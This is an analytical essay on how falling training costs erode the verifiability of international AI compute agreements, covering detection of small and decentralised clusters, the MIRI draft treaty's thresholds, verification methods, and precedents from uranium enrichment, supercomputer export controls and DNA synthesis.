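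As training gets cheaper, the limit on cluster size has to come down. More universities and ordinary companies then own clusters above the limit, so inspectors have more buildings to enter, although counting the chips once they are inside is no harder than before.

A chip training a model behaves much the same in a small run as in a large one, but a small run is harder to notice in a data centre that mostly serves customers. Reinforcement learning has also made training harder to distinguish from inference, because the model attempts many tasks during training. In the INTELLECT-2 project, the machines producing these attempts used four times as much compute as the machines updating the model, according to Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025).

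Finding out what a cluster is training has always been the hardest part of verification. A run's size is a rough guide to its danger as long as only a few developers can afford the largest runs. Once thousands of harmless runs are at least as large as a dangerous one, a verifier has to examine the code and data of each.

### How a violation shrinks out of sight

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) looks for the size at which each method of enforcing an AI agreement stops working. It divides enforcement into three tasks: stopping violations in monitored facilities, ensuring that new chips go to them, and finding undeclared chips. It concludes that finding undeclared chips becomes impractical first as compute limits fall.

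Satellites can reliably find data centres that draw more than about 10 megawatts, mainly by their cooling equipment. That is enough power for roughly 10,000 H100s, or about one kilowatt per chip. The table applies this ratio to three cluster sizes and assumes, as before, that each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second. The last column gives the judgment from *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025).

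| H100-equivalents | Approximate power | Largest training run in three months | Ease of finding |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100,000 | 100 megawatts | 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP | Easy |
| 1,000 | 1 megawatt | 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP | Unclear |
| 16 | 16 kilowatts | 5 × 10²² FLOP | Likely to be challenging |

If the compute needed for a forbidden capability falls 3× a year, a violation moves from the top row to the middle row in just over four years. If it falls 10× a year, the same move takes two years.

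The number of possible sites grows as their size shrinks. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an Epoch AI count of 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide. If each chip counts as one H100, they could form at most about 200 clusters of 100,000 chips, 20,000 clusters of 1,000, or 1.3 million clusters of 16. For comparison, the IAEA monitors just over 700 declared nuclear facilities.

False alarms also multiply as the number of buildings to check grows. If a check on electricity use wrongly flags 1 percent of compliant buildings, inspectors would make ten wasted visits among 1,000 very large electricity users, but 10,000 among a million buildings that draw as much power as a small cluster.

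None of this applies yet to the frontier. Epoch AI tracks 96 large AI data centres with a combined capacity of 19.6 gigawatts. They average about 200 megawatts each, 20 times the minimum size that satellites can reliably detect. Satellite images can also help check what owners say about their sites. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* examined one site in the United Arab Emirates and another in Memphis, and found inconsistencies between the companies' announcements and the images. But Epoch AI acknowledges in its methodology that images may not reveal who owns or uses the chips.

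Sales records and company documents can fill some of the gaps. Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the 20.2 million chips to the company that owns them. Of the rest, it attributes 1.12 million to China and 3.36 million to a mix of smaller known companies and unknown owners. This data is fairly complete for a rule about clusters of 100,000 chips, but it leaves out far too much for a rule about clusters of 16. It also doesn't show which building a chip is in.

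### A treaty with numbers in it

Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants governments to halt progress towards superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at every mental task. Their draft treaty is one of the most detailed proposals for limiting AI through compute. A coalition led by the United States and China would enforce these rules on new training runs:

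| Training compute | Rule |
| --- | --- |
| Up to 10²² FLOP | No approval or monitoring |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Advance report, written approval from American and Chinese inspectors, approved methods only |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Prohibited |

A separate limit of 10²³ FLOP covers further training of models that existed before the treaty. The ban would have blocked the training of some models that were already public when MIRI wrote the draft, such as DeepSeek-V3, which took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Scher and colleagues set its threshold low because nobody knows how much training produces a dangerous model, and to leave a margin for better algorithms.

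The treaty would also require any group of connected chips with more computing power or memory than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, to be in a declared facility that inspectors can visit. Countries would have 120 days to find and register all such clusters.

Scher and colleagues chose 16 chips partly because of how long such a cluster would take to reach the training limits. They assume that each H100 does fast, low-precision arithmetic at half its rated speed, so 16 of them perform about 1.58 × 10¹⁶ operations a second. Then

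10²² ÷ (1.58 × 10¹⁶) ≈ 633,000 seconds, or 7.3 days

and reaching 10²⁴ FLOP takes 100 times as long, or two years. An unmonitored cluster could therefore exceed the lower limit within days, but would need impractically long to reach the ban.

This reasoning holds only if the limits continue to correspond to the same capabilities, and recent progress suggests that this could change quickly. Training DeepSeek V4 Pro Base took far more compute than the treaty would allow, but Magic matched its loss with a run of about 1.5 × 10²³ FLOP, which is well below the ban's threshold. At the speed Scher and colleagues assume, 16 H100s could perform that much computation in about 110 days. The treaty would still require the developer to report the run, and the memory limit might rule it out on such a small cluster. But the two-year delay that the 16-chip rule was meant to impose would have shrunk to less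 than four months for a base model of that quality.

Scher and colleagues note that at 3× a year, the cluster size that needs monitoring also shrinks threefold a year. A limit of 16 H100s would have to fall to about five after one year and fewer than two after two. The draft treaty lets its technical body lower the limit, for example to eight, but Scher and colleagues already expect 16 to be hard to enforce, and chose it partly because a lower limit would be even less feasible. For this reason, the draft also restricts research into better algorithms.

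Scher and colleagues also disagree with those who would monitor only new chips because these will soon make up most of the world's computing power. They argue that the danger depends on the absolute number of unmonitored chips, not on their share of the total. They are right when a rule concerns a fixed capability. A million unmonitored chips would be a tiny fraction of a future stock of hundreds of millions, but still far more than a violator would need. The share matters more for a rule about the frontier.

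The MIRI draft would make violations easier to recognise, whatever the size of the cluster, by having countries avoid keeping AI chips in the same facilities as unrelated computers. The START I treaty of 1991 similarly forbade the superpowers from keeping long-range missiles at space-launch sites, so that inspectors would not confuse them with space rockets. Separating the chips would be expensive because data centres often mix them with other computers, and Scher and colleagues accept that countries might prefer harder inspections.

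### Training spread over many sites

Rules on cluster size assume that a large training run needs a large cluster. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) describes two ways this could stop being true. One developer could use several of its own clusters (distributed training), or many separate owners could contribute computers over the internet (decentralised training). Both could make training harder to detect and shut down.

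Distributed training by the largest companies is a minor problem for verification. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* describes a possible 10-gigawatt training run across a dozen sites. The sites would draw an average of more than 800 megawatts each, far above the minimum that a satellite can detect. Inspectors wouldn't have to search for the sites, though they would need to know that the sites were working together.

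Decentralised training over the internet is a more serious challenge. By the end of 2025, the largest such runs had used between 6 × 10²² and 6 × 10²³ FLOP, according to Epoch AI, about 1,000 times less than the largest models of the time. The biggest active network was about 300 times slower than a leading data centre. However, decentralised runs had grown about 20× a year since 2020, compared with 5× a year for frontier training. If both rates held, decentralised training would catch up in about five and a half years.

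Epoch AI expects decentralised training projects to struggle to assemble enough chips. The largest volunteer computing project so far, Folding@home, peaked at 2.43 × 10¹⁸ operations a second. A network of that speed could complete a training run of about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 100 days, which is similar to the compute used to train GPT-4 but far below today's frontier. Epoch AI thinks decentralised networks could grow 30 to 3,000 times larger, but are unlikely to match the frontier this decade.

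Spreading the work across sites also wastes compute. Going from one site to eight is like losing a third of the compute, and a rough extrapolation suggests that a developer using 10,000 sites would need six times as much for the same result. If the compute needed for a capability falls 10× a year, less than a year of progress would offset this increase.

How reassuring this is depends on the rule. A rule about frontier models has a wide margin. The MIRI treaty has almost none, because every run Epoch AI counted was already above the treaty's 10²² FLOP threshold for monitoring. Another year of growth at the same rate would have taken the largest run past the level at which the treaty bans training. Epoch AI warns that, because of decentralised projects, regulators who watch large data centres can't reach models below a certain size.

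So far, though, these projects have publicly advertised for contributors and published their results, so an inspector can find them without satellites. A secret project couldn't recruit thousands of strangers, so it would have to obtain its own chips. This is probably why Kryś and colleagues stress that export controls remain useful even if training no longer needs one big building.

### Six layers of verification

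Satellites and power meters are only part of what a verifier could use. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, describe six largely independent layers of verification:

- security features inside AI chips
- devices that record the data passing between chips
- sensors that measure power use and other physical signs of activity
- programmes for whistleblowers
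- interviews with staff
- national intelligence agencies

Each layer, if fully developed, is meant to verify compliance by itself, so that several together would provide backup. Satellite images and inspections of suspected sites are meant as supplements, because neither is reliable enough alone.

A verifier has to confirm that declared work is what its owner says it is, that this work follows the rules, that declared clusters are doing no undeclared work, and that no undeclared clusters exist. The system is only about as reliable as the weakest of these checks, because a violator can choose where to break the rules. For example, even excellent monitoring of known data centres does little good if a country can hide another one.

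Baker and colleagues limit their claims to activities that use thousands of advanced chips for several months. They intend this threshold to rise with the frontier, and suggest that a threshold of hundreds of thousands of chips might already be practical. Their optimism is therefore about frontier AI, not small clusters.

### Which layers depend on size

Several of these methods catch a violator because a violation involves many chips or many people. If a violation involves *n* of them, and each independently has a probability *p* of giving it away, the chance of detection is

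1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

Aarne and Petrie use this formula for the security processors they want to attach to AI chips. If inspectors thoroughly test one finished device in every 1,000, they have a 63 percent chance of catching at least one of 1,000 compromised devices. If a violation takes only 16 devices, the same inspections have a 1.6 percent chance of catching one. To restore the 63 percent chance, inspectors would have to test about one device in 16.

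Whistleblowing also becomes less likely as fewer people work on a project. OpenAI's paper on GPT-4 lists 287 contributors. If each had a 1 percent chance of reporting a violation, the chance of at least one report would be 94 percent. With ten people, it would be below 10 percent. The 1 percent is invented, and real people don't decide independently, since a government would choose the most loyal staff for a secret project. That would make a report from a small team even less likely. Cheaper compute reduces the number of people needed to build and run the data centre, and Baker and colleagues expect AI systems to take over some of the engineering as well.

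Sensors have a different weakness, which is measurement error. A verifier would check a data centre by comparing the computation implied by its power use with the computation its owner has declared. If this comparison is accurate to within 1 percent, it could miss the work of 1,000 chips in a data centre with 100,000. That margin is too small to hide the training of a forbidden model that needs 50,000 chips, but it could hide the training of one that needs 500.

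For this reason, Koopmanschap and Barten seem slightly too confident about monitoring known facilities. They argue that it can survive falling limits because inspectors check each chip individually and can cut off the power as a last resort. This is true of checks on individual chips, but much less so of sensors that measure a whole building.

Security features inside chips hardly depend on cluster size. One such feature, secure boot, allows a chip to run only approved system software, which could keep a signed record of every model the chip trains. A stricter version would disable the chip unless the verifier regularly renewed its licence, so even a hidden chip would soon become useless. Devices that record data traffic also work on small clusters, provided the verifier knows where the clusters are. Baker and colleagues think chip security features and traffic recorders might be able to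 check even small-scale use of frontier models, whereas sensors and the methods that rely on people probably could not.

Supply records also remain reliable, because so few factories make advanced AI chips. A verifier could record every new chip when it leaves the factory and follow it to a declared data centre. Koopmanschap and Barten expect this to work at any cluster size, although losses in transit matter more as the number of chips needed falls. Their analysis excludes consumer graphics cards and ordinary processors, so it doesn't apply once those are enough to train a dangerous model.

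### How ready the methods are

Supply records could be useful soonest. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) examines checks that the United States could introduce in about a year. These would establish whether exported chips are still where they should be, whether their buyers and users are legitimate, and whether anyone is using them for a prohibited purpose. Officials, exporters or approved auditors could carry out the checks, which could later support an international agreement.

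Methods that rely on people need little new technology. Governments already have intelligence agencies, and could set up interviews and whistleblower programmes fairly quickly. Nobody knows how well these methods would work against a state determined to keep a secret.

The technical layers are much further off. Ansari rates 20 hardware mechanisms on a four-point scale from "currently deployable" to "speculative". Cloud companies' billing records and electricity monitoring that only needs to find large clusters are deployable now. A meter inside each chip to count its operations still needs research and development.

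Security blocks would take up little space on a chip, but they would be hard to secure against a government that owns the chip and can take it apart. One design uses 10,000 blocks, each with fewer than 40,000 transistors. Together they would use at most 400 million transistors, or 0.5 percent of the 80 billion on an H100. Security features in ordinary processors have a poor record. Baker and colleagues cite an Intel report that counted 55 vulnerabilities in comparable Intel and AMD technology in 2024 alone.

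Flaws in the hardware itself usually can't be repaired after manufacture. Baker and colleagues estimate that replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. At the same price, replacing all 20.2 million chips in Epoch AI's count would cost about $600 billion.

Some devices outside the chip would avoid that expense, because technicians could add them to existing data centres. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026) proposes a design that sends a record of a cluster's data traffic to a separate facility for checking, without needing a processor that both sides trust. The next step is to build a demonstration device. Equipping the world's data centres would then require a very large number of devices, possibly one for every chip.

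| Method | Effect of smaller clusters | Readiness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Satellite images | Unreliable below about 10,000 chips | In use |
| Whistleblowers, interviews, intelligence | Weaker, because fewer people are involved | In use or quick to set up |
| Power and other sensors | Weaker, because of measurement error | Unsolved technical problems |
| Supply records for new chips | Little | About a year for export checks |
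| Devices that record data traffic | Little, if the cluster is known | Design stage |
| Security features in chips | Little, if the chip has them | 18 months to 4 years, then about 4 years to spread |

Apart from supply records, the methods that work best for small clusters are the least developed. Ansari similarly finds that the mechanisms most needed to verify treaties are the least mature. The time estimates for security features in chips add up to between 5.5 and 8 years. If the number of chips needed falls 3× a year, a run that now needs 100,000 chips would need about 240 after even 5.5 years.

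A rule about the location and size of frontier clusters still deserves a medium to high verifiability score, but a rule against reproducing GPT-4's capabilities deserves a low one. Reproducing them may take 50 chips or fewer, and no method in use today can detect a training run that small.

### What governments could not undo

A government might decide to wait and negotiate an agreement only when the danger is obvious. Barnett, who is also one of the MIRI treaty's authors, asks which developments would by then have made restraint impossible. *The Closing Window* lists 15 of them in four groups and rates how hard each would be to reverse:

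| Group | Reversible | Difficult to reverse | Almost impossible to reverse |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Control of hardware | States defeat the monitoring of chips | Governments lose track of existing chips or new production | |
| Training limits | | Distributed training improves; restrictions on research fail | Algorithms keep improving; new methods need less training compute |
| Dangerous models | | | Someone develops a catastrophically dangerous model, releases it, or releases one that can operate without people |
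| Politics | AI companies gain influence; states refuse verification; states fail to deter violations | Society comes to depend on AI; the balance of power between countries changes | |

Most of the reversible entries are political, while better algorithms, which make compute cheaper, are in the last column. This supports Barnett's case for acting early, though the ratings are one researcher's judgments and don't estimate how likely each development is.

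The rating for states that refuse verification may be too hopeful. Barnett points out that the United States and the Soviet Union accepted intrusive inspections under the START treaties despite deep distrust. The Biological Weapons Convention, however, still has no comparable system after half a century. Even a government that has declared all its chips would need to convince its rivals that it had, which could mean letting them into military data centres.

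The entries on dangerous models matter most for verification because they change what inspectors have to look for. Barnett estimates that a frontier model may need 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train, but only a few to run. Until a dangerous model exists, a verifier can concentrate on large training clusters and not monitor inference, which is mostly the MIRI treaty's approach. Once one exists, any cluster able to run it could be in violation.

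If training a model takes 100,000 chips and a single eight-chip server can run it, the smallest cluster that matters for verification becomes 12,500 times smaller on the day training ends. If training costs fell 10× a year, the same reduction would take more than four years, and at 3× a year it would take more than eight.

Inspectors would then have to monitor inference too. They could check that chips run only approved models, or use automatic classifiers to look for forbidden work in users' prompts and the model's answers. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) concludes that using such classifiers to detect banned AI research would give high confidence only if they covered virtually every relevant cluster.

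Deleting the model would not restore the earlier situation, because the developer could not prove to a rival government that it had deleted every copy. An ordinary training run stores many copies of the weights on different machines and saves more as it goes. The weights of the largest open models take up only about one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. The rival would therefore have to keep watching for a model that might no longer exist.

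## How enrichment, supercomputers and DNA synthesis changed over time

The technologies that people compare with AI have changed too. During the Second World War, enriching uranium took one of the largest factories in the world. In the 1980s, US export rules for supercomputers covered only about ten models. In the 1990s, sequencing a human genome took an international research programme. All three technologies later became far cheaper, and governments had to adapt their controls.

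### Uranium enrichment

Less than 1 percent of natural uranium is the isotope that weapons need, and enrichment raises that share. The wartime American plant used gaseous diffusion, which pumps uranium gas through a long series of porous barriers. A gas centrifuge enriches uranium by spinning the gas, and uses far less electricity.

*Progress in uranium enrichment for weapons* (Milan, 2025) quotes R. Scott Kemp, a nuclear engineer at MIT, comparing the two enrichment methods. The wartime plant used almost three times as much electricity as the city of Detroit. By the 1960s, a few engineers and a few dozen technicians could build a centrifuge plant able to supply one bomb a year. It would fit in a school cafeteria and run on one diesel generator, and by 2014 it might have cost as little as $20 million. The comparison shows how small a plant inspectors now have to worry about, but it isn't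 a clean measure of efficiency because the two plants had different outputs.

Enrichment's verifiability score fell as a result. A factory that used more power than a large city was hard to hide, but a centrifuge plant can look like any other industrial building. Inspectors can still weigh and count uranium at declared sites, so the high score enrichment usually gets remains fair there, but medium is more realistic for a secret plant.

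There is more disagreement about how far the chokepoint score fell. Kemp (2014) argues in *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes* that nearly every state could build basic centrifuges without foreign help or materials that exporters can control. He draws on the history of centrifuge development in twenty countries and on declassified American and British government studies. According to MIT News' *3 Questions*, he found that today's policies would not have stopped past programmes. He concludes that governments may have to focus on why states want nuclear weapons.

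Pakistan's programme is some evidence that supply still matters. Physics Today's *The gas centrifuge and nuclear weapons proliferation* describes how the metallurgist Abdul Qadeer Khan copied centrifuge blueprints while working in the Netherlands for Urenco, a European enrichment company. He then used the designs and his European contacts to build a plant in Pakistan. If a state with trained engineers could easily have developed centrifuges alone, this help would have mattered much less. Denying such help probably delays a state by years, even if it can't stop a determined one.

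Only ten states have ever built nuclear weapons, which could mean that supply controls work or that few governments want the weapons. Jenkins notes in *Rethinking the Prevention of Nuclear Proliferation* that American experts have disagreed about this since 1945. A medium chokepoint score seems reasonable for a small weapons programme, since controls can delay one but have clear limits.

Governments responded to the spread of nuclear technology by tightening export controls and inspections. Exporting countries formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group after India's nuclear test in 1974. In 1997, after inspectors discovered a secret programme in Iraq, the IAEA adopted an additional agreement that gives them wider access in countries that accept it. Inspectors now look for undeclared plants as well as checking declared ones.

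Commercial uranium enrichment remained highly concentrated throughout. The World Nuclear Association's *Uranium Enrichment* lists four operators, Urenco and one each from China, France and Russia, with 99.8 percent of the world's capacity in 2022. A country that wants fuel for many power stations still depends on them unless it spends heavily on its own industry. But the capacity needed to enrich enough uranium for one bomb a year is fixed, and it became much easier to reach even though very few operators still ran the largest plants.

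Centrifuges improved slowly. Nuclear Engineering International's *Tracking the technology* reports that Urenco's partners raised the output of each machine roughly a hundredfold by 2004. Even if all that gain came after the company's founding in 1971, output per machine grew by a factor of only about 1.15 a year. France opened a large diffusion plant as late as 1978, and its centrifuge replacement did not start commercial operation until 2011.

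### The lower bound of controllability

Supercomputers are a closer precedent for compute governance because export rules measured them by their speed. The United States and Japan, then the main producers, agreed in 1984 to coordinate their exports. At first they controlled a list of named machines. In 1991 they replaced the list with a limit of 195 MTOPS (millions of theoretical operations per second), above which a sale needed special safeguards.

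Ordinary computers soon exceeded this limit. In early 1993, an employee of the workstation maker Silicon Graphics complained to President Clinton that the company's products now counted as supercomputers. Governments raised the limit to 1,500 MTOPS a year later, but by 1995 the new limit was also out of date.

Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart (1995), in *Building on the Basics*, a study for the US government, proposed a more systematic way to choose the limit. Their lower bound of controllability is the speed below which governments and companies cannot realistically keep computers away from a country. It is the higher of two figures:

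- the speed of the fastest machine whose sale and resale nobody can effectively control
- the speed of the fastest machine that the countries of concern already have

Six features make a machine hard to control: it is small, it is old enough to have a second-hand market, owners can upgrade it themselves, many are in use, dealers rather than the manufacturer sell it, and the cheapest version costs little. Companies gave Goodman and colleagues estimates, ranging from 200 to several thousand, of how many machines there can be before tracking becomes difficult. Half a million dollars was an important price threshold because many university and company departments could spend that much without special approval.

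Silicon Graphics' Challenge computers had most of these features. Several thousand were in use, and the company sold many through dealers. A buyer could get a small version below the export limit for a few hundred thousand dollars or less, then add processors without the manufacturer finding out. Goodman and colleagues assumed that a machine of this type becomes uncontrollable about two years after it goes on sale.

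They put the lower bound at 4,000 to 5,000 MTOPS in mid-1995, roughly three times the official limit. They expected the lower bound to reach 7,500 MTOPS by late 1996 or 1997 and to pass 16,000 before the end of the decade.

An export limit is also useful only if it can prevent some military use. Each use needs a minimum computing speed, which tends to fall as algorithms and software improve. Once the lower bound passes that minimum, export controls can no longer prevent the use. Goodman and colleagues found that one group of military research tasks started at about 7,000 MTOPS and a group of battlefield tasks at about 10,000. On their projection, the lower bound would pass the first group within about two years.

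Many uses already required less computing power than the export limit. *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* (McLoughlin and Fergusson, 2006) reports that engineers designed the F-22, then the most advanced American fighter aircraft, on a Cray supercomputer rated at 958 MTOPS. By 2004, most new desktop computers were rated at 6 to 12 times that speed and at least 30 times the 1991 export limit.

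The GAO, which audits the government for Congress, objected in *Export Controls* (1998) that the study lacked evidence that these computers were uncontrollable and did not assess how countries of concern could use them. The criticism was fair, and Goodman and colleagues had themselves called controllability partly subjective. But events soon supported their main conclusion, and if anything they had been too cautious.

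### Thirty years of rising limits

From 1996 the limit depended on the destination. The table below gives the limit for civilian buyers in the group of countries that included China, Russia and India. Military buyers had a lower limit until August 2000.

| Date | Limit (MTOPS) | Computers available around then |
| --- | --- | --- |
| June 1991 | 195 | Workstations passed the limit by 1993 |
| February 1994 | 1,500 | Uncontrollable machines reached 4,000 to 5,000 in 1995 |
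| January 1996 | 7,000 | |
| July 1999 | 12,300 | Clusters of ordinary parts reached 70,000 |
| February 2000 | 20,000 | |
| August 2000 | 28,000 | |
| January 2001 | 85,000 | |
| January 2002 | 190,000 | A popular 32-processor server reached 190,000 |

The first two limits come from Goodman and colleagues, and most of the others come from McLoughlin and Fergusson. Commerce Department rules confirm the 28,000 limit (Bureau of Export Administration, 2000) and the 85,000 limit (Bureau of Export Administration, *Implementation of Presidential Announcement of January 10, 2001*, 2001). The 2001 rule was the sixth revision since 1993.

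According to a White House fact sheet archived by the Bureau of Industry and Security, the government raised the limits in 1999 because it had concluded that it could not control computers of 6,500 MTOPS or less, and it wanted limits that would last at least six months. But a 1997 law required six months' notice to Congress before some of the changes could take effect, so a new limit could already be out of date when it first applied.

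Raising the limit didn't solve the problem of clusters, which link many ordinary computers together. Goodman and colleagues had mostly set clusters aside because slow connections made them poor at problems whose parts must constantly exchange data. This was reasonable in 1995, and people now raise a similar objection to training AI models over the internet. By 1999, however, clusters built from easily available parts had reached 70,000 MTOPS, two and a half times the limit the government set a year later. GAO's *Export Controls* (2000) called the export control system ineffective for this reason. Officials at the Los Alamos nuclear laboratory told GAO that people around the world, including in China and India, knew how to build clusters, though running one well was harder.

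Verification also became harder. Manufacturers used to send their own technicians to maintain each supercomputer, so they noticed if a customer moved or misused it. They largely lost this information when dealers began selling fast machines that needed no such visits. McLoughlin and Fergusson describe how a Russian nuclear weapons laboratory obtained 16 IBM computers by evading the licensing rules. Moving them to a civilian centre took two years of negotiation. American officials also found a Sun computer at a Chinese military institute and got it back. Inspectors could sometimes find a machine, but by January 2002 they had a backlog of about 700 checks on exported technology, including computers that no longer needed a licence.

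In 2006 the government replaced the measure itself. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006) explains that MTOPS could not adequately distinguish clusters of ordinary chips from specialised supercomputers. The new measure, weighted teraflops (WT), is the number of trillions of high-precision operations a machine can do each second, multiplied by 0.9 for vector processors, a type found in specialised supercomputers, and by 0.3 for others. The first limit was 0.75 WT, so a machine with ordinary processors could reach 2.5 teraflops (0.75 ÷ 0.3) before it needed a licence, while one with vector processors could reach only 0.83. The bureau accepted that China could already build fast clusters from ordinary parts, and concentrated on high-end machines.

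The new limits also rose. The bureau's *Wassenaar Arrangement 2015 Plenary Agreements Implementation* (2016) raised the limit from 8 to 12.5 WT. Its *Implementation of 2021 Wassenaar Arrangement Decisions* (2023) raised it from 29 to 70 WT, which the participating governments expected to be enough for a few years.

Meanwhile, the United States had begun to control chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) describes rules, first issued in October 2022, that cover advanced chips as well as supercomputers. This addresses the weakness that GAO found, since even a cluster of small machines needs chips. Controlling chips would not have worked in 2003, when the government released most general-purpose processors from control because phones and personal computers used them. Chips for training frontier models are more specialized, for now.

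The chokepoint score for any fixed level of computing fell to low within a few years, while the fastest machines stayed under control. But controlling the fastest machines protected less than it seemed to. Goodman and colleagues suspected in 1995 that computers beyond the reach of controls could already handle most military uses, or would be able to by 2000.

### DNA sequencing and synthesis

Sequencing means reading DNA, and synthesis means making it to order. The two have become cheaper at very different speeds.

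The Centre for Future Generations' *Emerging biotech atlas part two* puts the cost of the Human Genome Project, which ended in 2003, at €2.5 billion. Sequencing a genome cost about €1 million in 2007 and €100,000 in 2010, and now costs as little as €100 to €200. The €2.5 billion covered a whole research programme, so 2007 is a fairer starting point for measuring the trend. Since then, the price has fallen by a factor of about 1.6 a year.

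Sequencing also takes much less labour. *DNA Synthesis and Sequencing Costs and Productivity for 2025*, by the analyst Rob Carlson (synthesis.cc, 2025), describes a machine that can sequence more than 30,000 human genomes a year. Starting a run takes about an hour of a person's time.

Synthesis prices have fallen much more slowly, and the data are worse. *On DNA and Transistors*, an earlier post by Carlson, gives a 2014 price of $0.34 per base pair (one unit of double-stranded DNA) from the company GenScript. A more recent advertisement, GENEWIZ's *Gene Synthesis & DNA Synthesis Services*, offers $0.07. If the two products are comparable and the advertisement dates from about 2025, the price fell by a factor of only about 1.15 a year. Carlson thought GenScript's figure sounded too high. If so, the price fell even more slowly.

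synthesis.cc's *DNA Synthesis Cost Data* (2022) adds that companies have often sold synthetic DNA for less than it cost them to make. As with the price of using AI models, a falling price may partly reflect losses that investors are covering.

No supplier dominates synthetic DNA the way TSMC dominates chips. GenScript believed it was the largest gene-synthesis company in 2014, but it had only about a quarter of a world market worth $137 million. Some companies now also sell benchtop machines that let customers make short pieces of DNA in their own laboratories. It is hard to tell how fast these machines are improving, because Carlson has no performance figures for commercial synthesis machines from after 2008. But he thinks the machines companies build for their own use have become much more productive.

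Because equipment and suppliers were so widespread, controls moved to the point of sale. In 2009 several large companies formed a consortium whose members compare orders with known dangerous sequences and verify customers' identities. The US government published voluntary screening guidance in 2010 and extended it to makers of benchtop machines in 2023. Screening is a modest chokepoint as long as most people order from companies that take part. Customers can avoid screening by buying from a company that doesn't do it or by owning a machine without built-in checks.

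The snapshot score of low to medium therefore still fits synthesis on both measures, though that score now depends more on sellers' cooperation. The falling cost of sequencing has also helped enforcers, since public-health authorities can identify an unusual pathogen faster and for less money.

### How the rates compare with AI's

The table below puts the rates side by side and shows how long a hundredfold change would take at each.

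| Technology | What changed | Change per year | Years for a hundredfold change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Uranium enrichment | Output per centrifuge, 1971 to 2004 | At most 1.15× | 33 |
| DNA synthesis | Price per base pair since 2014 | About 1.15× | 33 |
| Supercomputers | US export limit, 2006 to 2023 | 1.3× | 17 |
| DNA sequencing | Price per genome since 2007 | 1.6× to 1.9× | 7 to 10 |
| Supercomputers | US export limit, 1991 to 2002 | 1.9× | 7 |
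| AI training | Compute for a fixed capability | 3× to 10× | 2 to 4 |

The higher figure for sequencing comes from Roodman and Bye, who say that the price of using AI falls "four times faster" than the price of sequencing. They seem to be comparing exponential rates, so their 13× a year for AI corresponds to 13^(1/4), or about 1.9× a year, for sequencing, rather than 13/4, or 3.25×. They put ordinary computing at a sixth of AI's speed, which is about 1.5× a year.

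These rates don't all measure the same thing. An export limit is a political decision that lags behind the technology, and the price of DNA includes the seller's profit or loss. But even the lower estimate for AI is well above every other rate in the table. The difference matters for laws that take time to change. During the six months' notice that Congress required, computers improving at 1.9× a year become about 1.4 times as fast. If the compute needed for an AI capability falls 10× a year, it drops to less than a third in that time.

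A yearly rate also misses sudden changes of method. The switch from diffusion to centrifuges did more to make secret plants possible than all later improvements in centrifuges, since Kemp argues that the basic 1960s design is enough for a secret plant. Publishing a model's weights has a similarly sudden effect.

The lower bound of controllability also applies to AI. Faster machines caused most of the change for supercomputers, but with AI, the compute needed for a given capability is also falling quickly. Suppose a dangerous model takes 10²⁵ FLOP to train, and a cluster of 16 H100s, too small for inspectors to find, can do 5 × 10²² FLOP in three months. The model needs 200 times more compute than the cluster can provide in that time. If clusters of the same price become 1.4× faster each year and nothing else changes, that gap closes in almost 16 years. If software also cuts the required compute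 by a factor of 3 each year, the gap closes in under four years. With a factor of 10, it closes in two.

### Which technology AI is coming to resemble

Only some parts of AI fit a common view that it started out like nuclear technology and is turning into something like biotechnology or software.

The nuclear comparison still holds for advanced chips, whose supply may now be easier to control than that of centrifuges. If Kemp is right, nearly every state can build a basic centrifuge on its own. No state can yet make the most advanced chips without lithography machines from ASML. In this respect, chipmaking today is more like uranium enrichment when it relied on gaseous diffusion, which took an enormous industrial effort that very few countries could attempt. A cheaper way to make chips could let more countries produce them, as the centrifuge did for enriched uranium, but no such method seems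 close.

The world's 20 million or so frontier AI chips already in use are enough for about 2.5 million eight-chip servers, and the chips for one server cost about $240,000. Such a server is plainly uncontrollable by the tests that Goodman and colleagues used, because it is small, fairly cheap and far too common to track by ordinary sales records. A frontier data centre is still controllable by the same tests, because such sites are few and conspicuous.

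Training an AI model to match older capabilities is becoming more like biotechnology. The work takes skilled people and modest equipment, can happen in an ordinary building, and looks like harmless research from outside. The controls are similar too. A cloud company that rents out chips can check its customers and look for suspicious work, much as a DNA company screens its orders, but people who own their own chips or DNA synthesizer can avoid these checks. The price of DNA synthesis falls by a factor of 1.15 a year, so screening rules have decades to adapt to a hundredfold fall, while rules for AI training may have two to four years.

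A trained model's weights are most like software, since they are as easy to copy and as hard to recall as the encryption products the United States once tried to control. The remaining difference is that a large model needs a server with costly chips, while encryption runs on any computer.

| Part of AI | Closest comparison | Main difference |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Making advanced chips | Uranium enrichment before centrifuges | Chips have many civilian buyers |
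| Chips already in use | Workstations of the 1990s | Fewer suppliers |
| Training at the frontier | Supercomputers | Required clusters keep growing |
| Training an older capability | Biotechnology | Costs fall much faster |
| Published or stolen weights | Software | Large models need costly chips to run |

Individual AI capabilities therefore move between categories, rather than AI as a whole. A new capability starts out like nuclear technology, because training it takes scarce chips and a conspicuous site. It becomes more like biotechnology as training gets cheaper, and like software as soon as someone publishes or steals the weights. Most capabilities probably skip the biotechnology stage, because open-weight models trail the frontier by only four to ten months, and people can download them long before a small laboratory could afford to train them.

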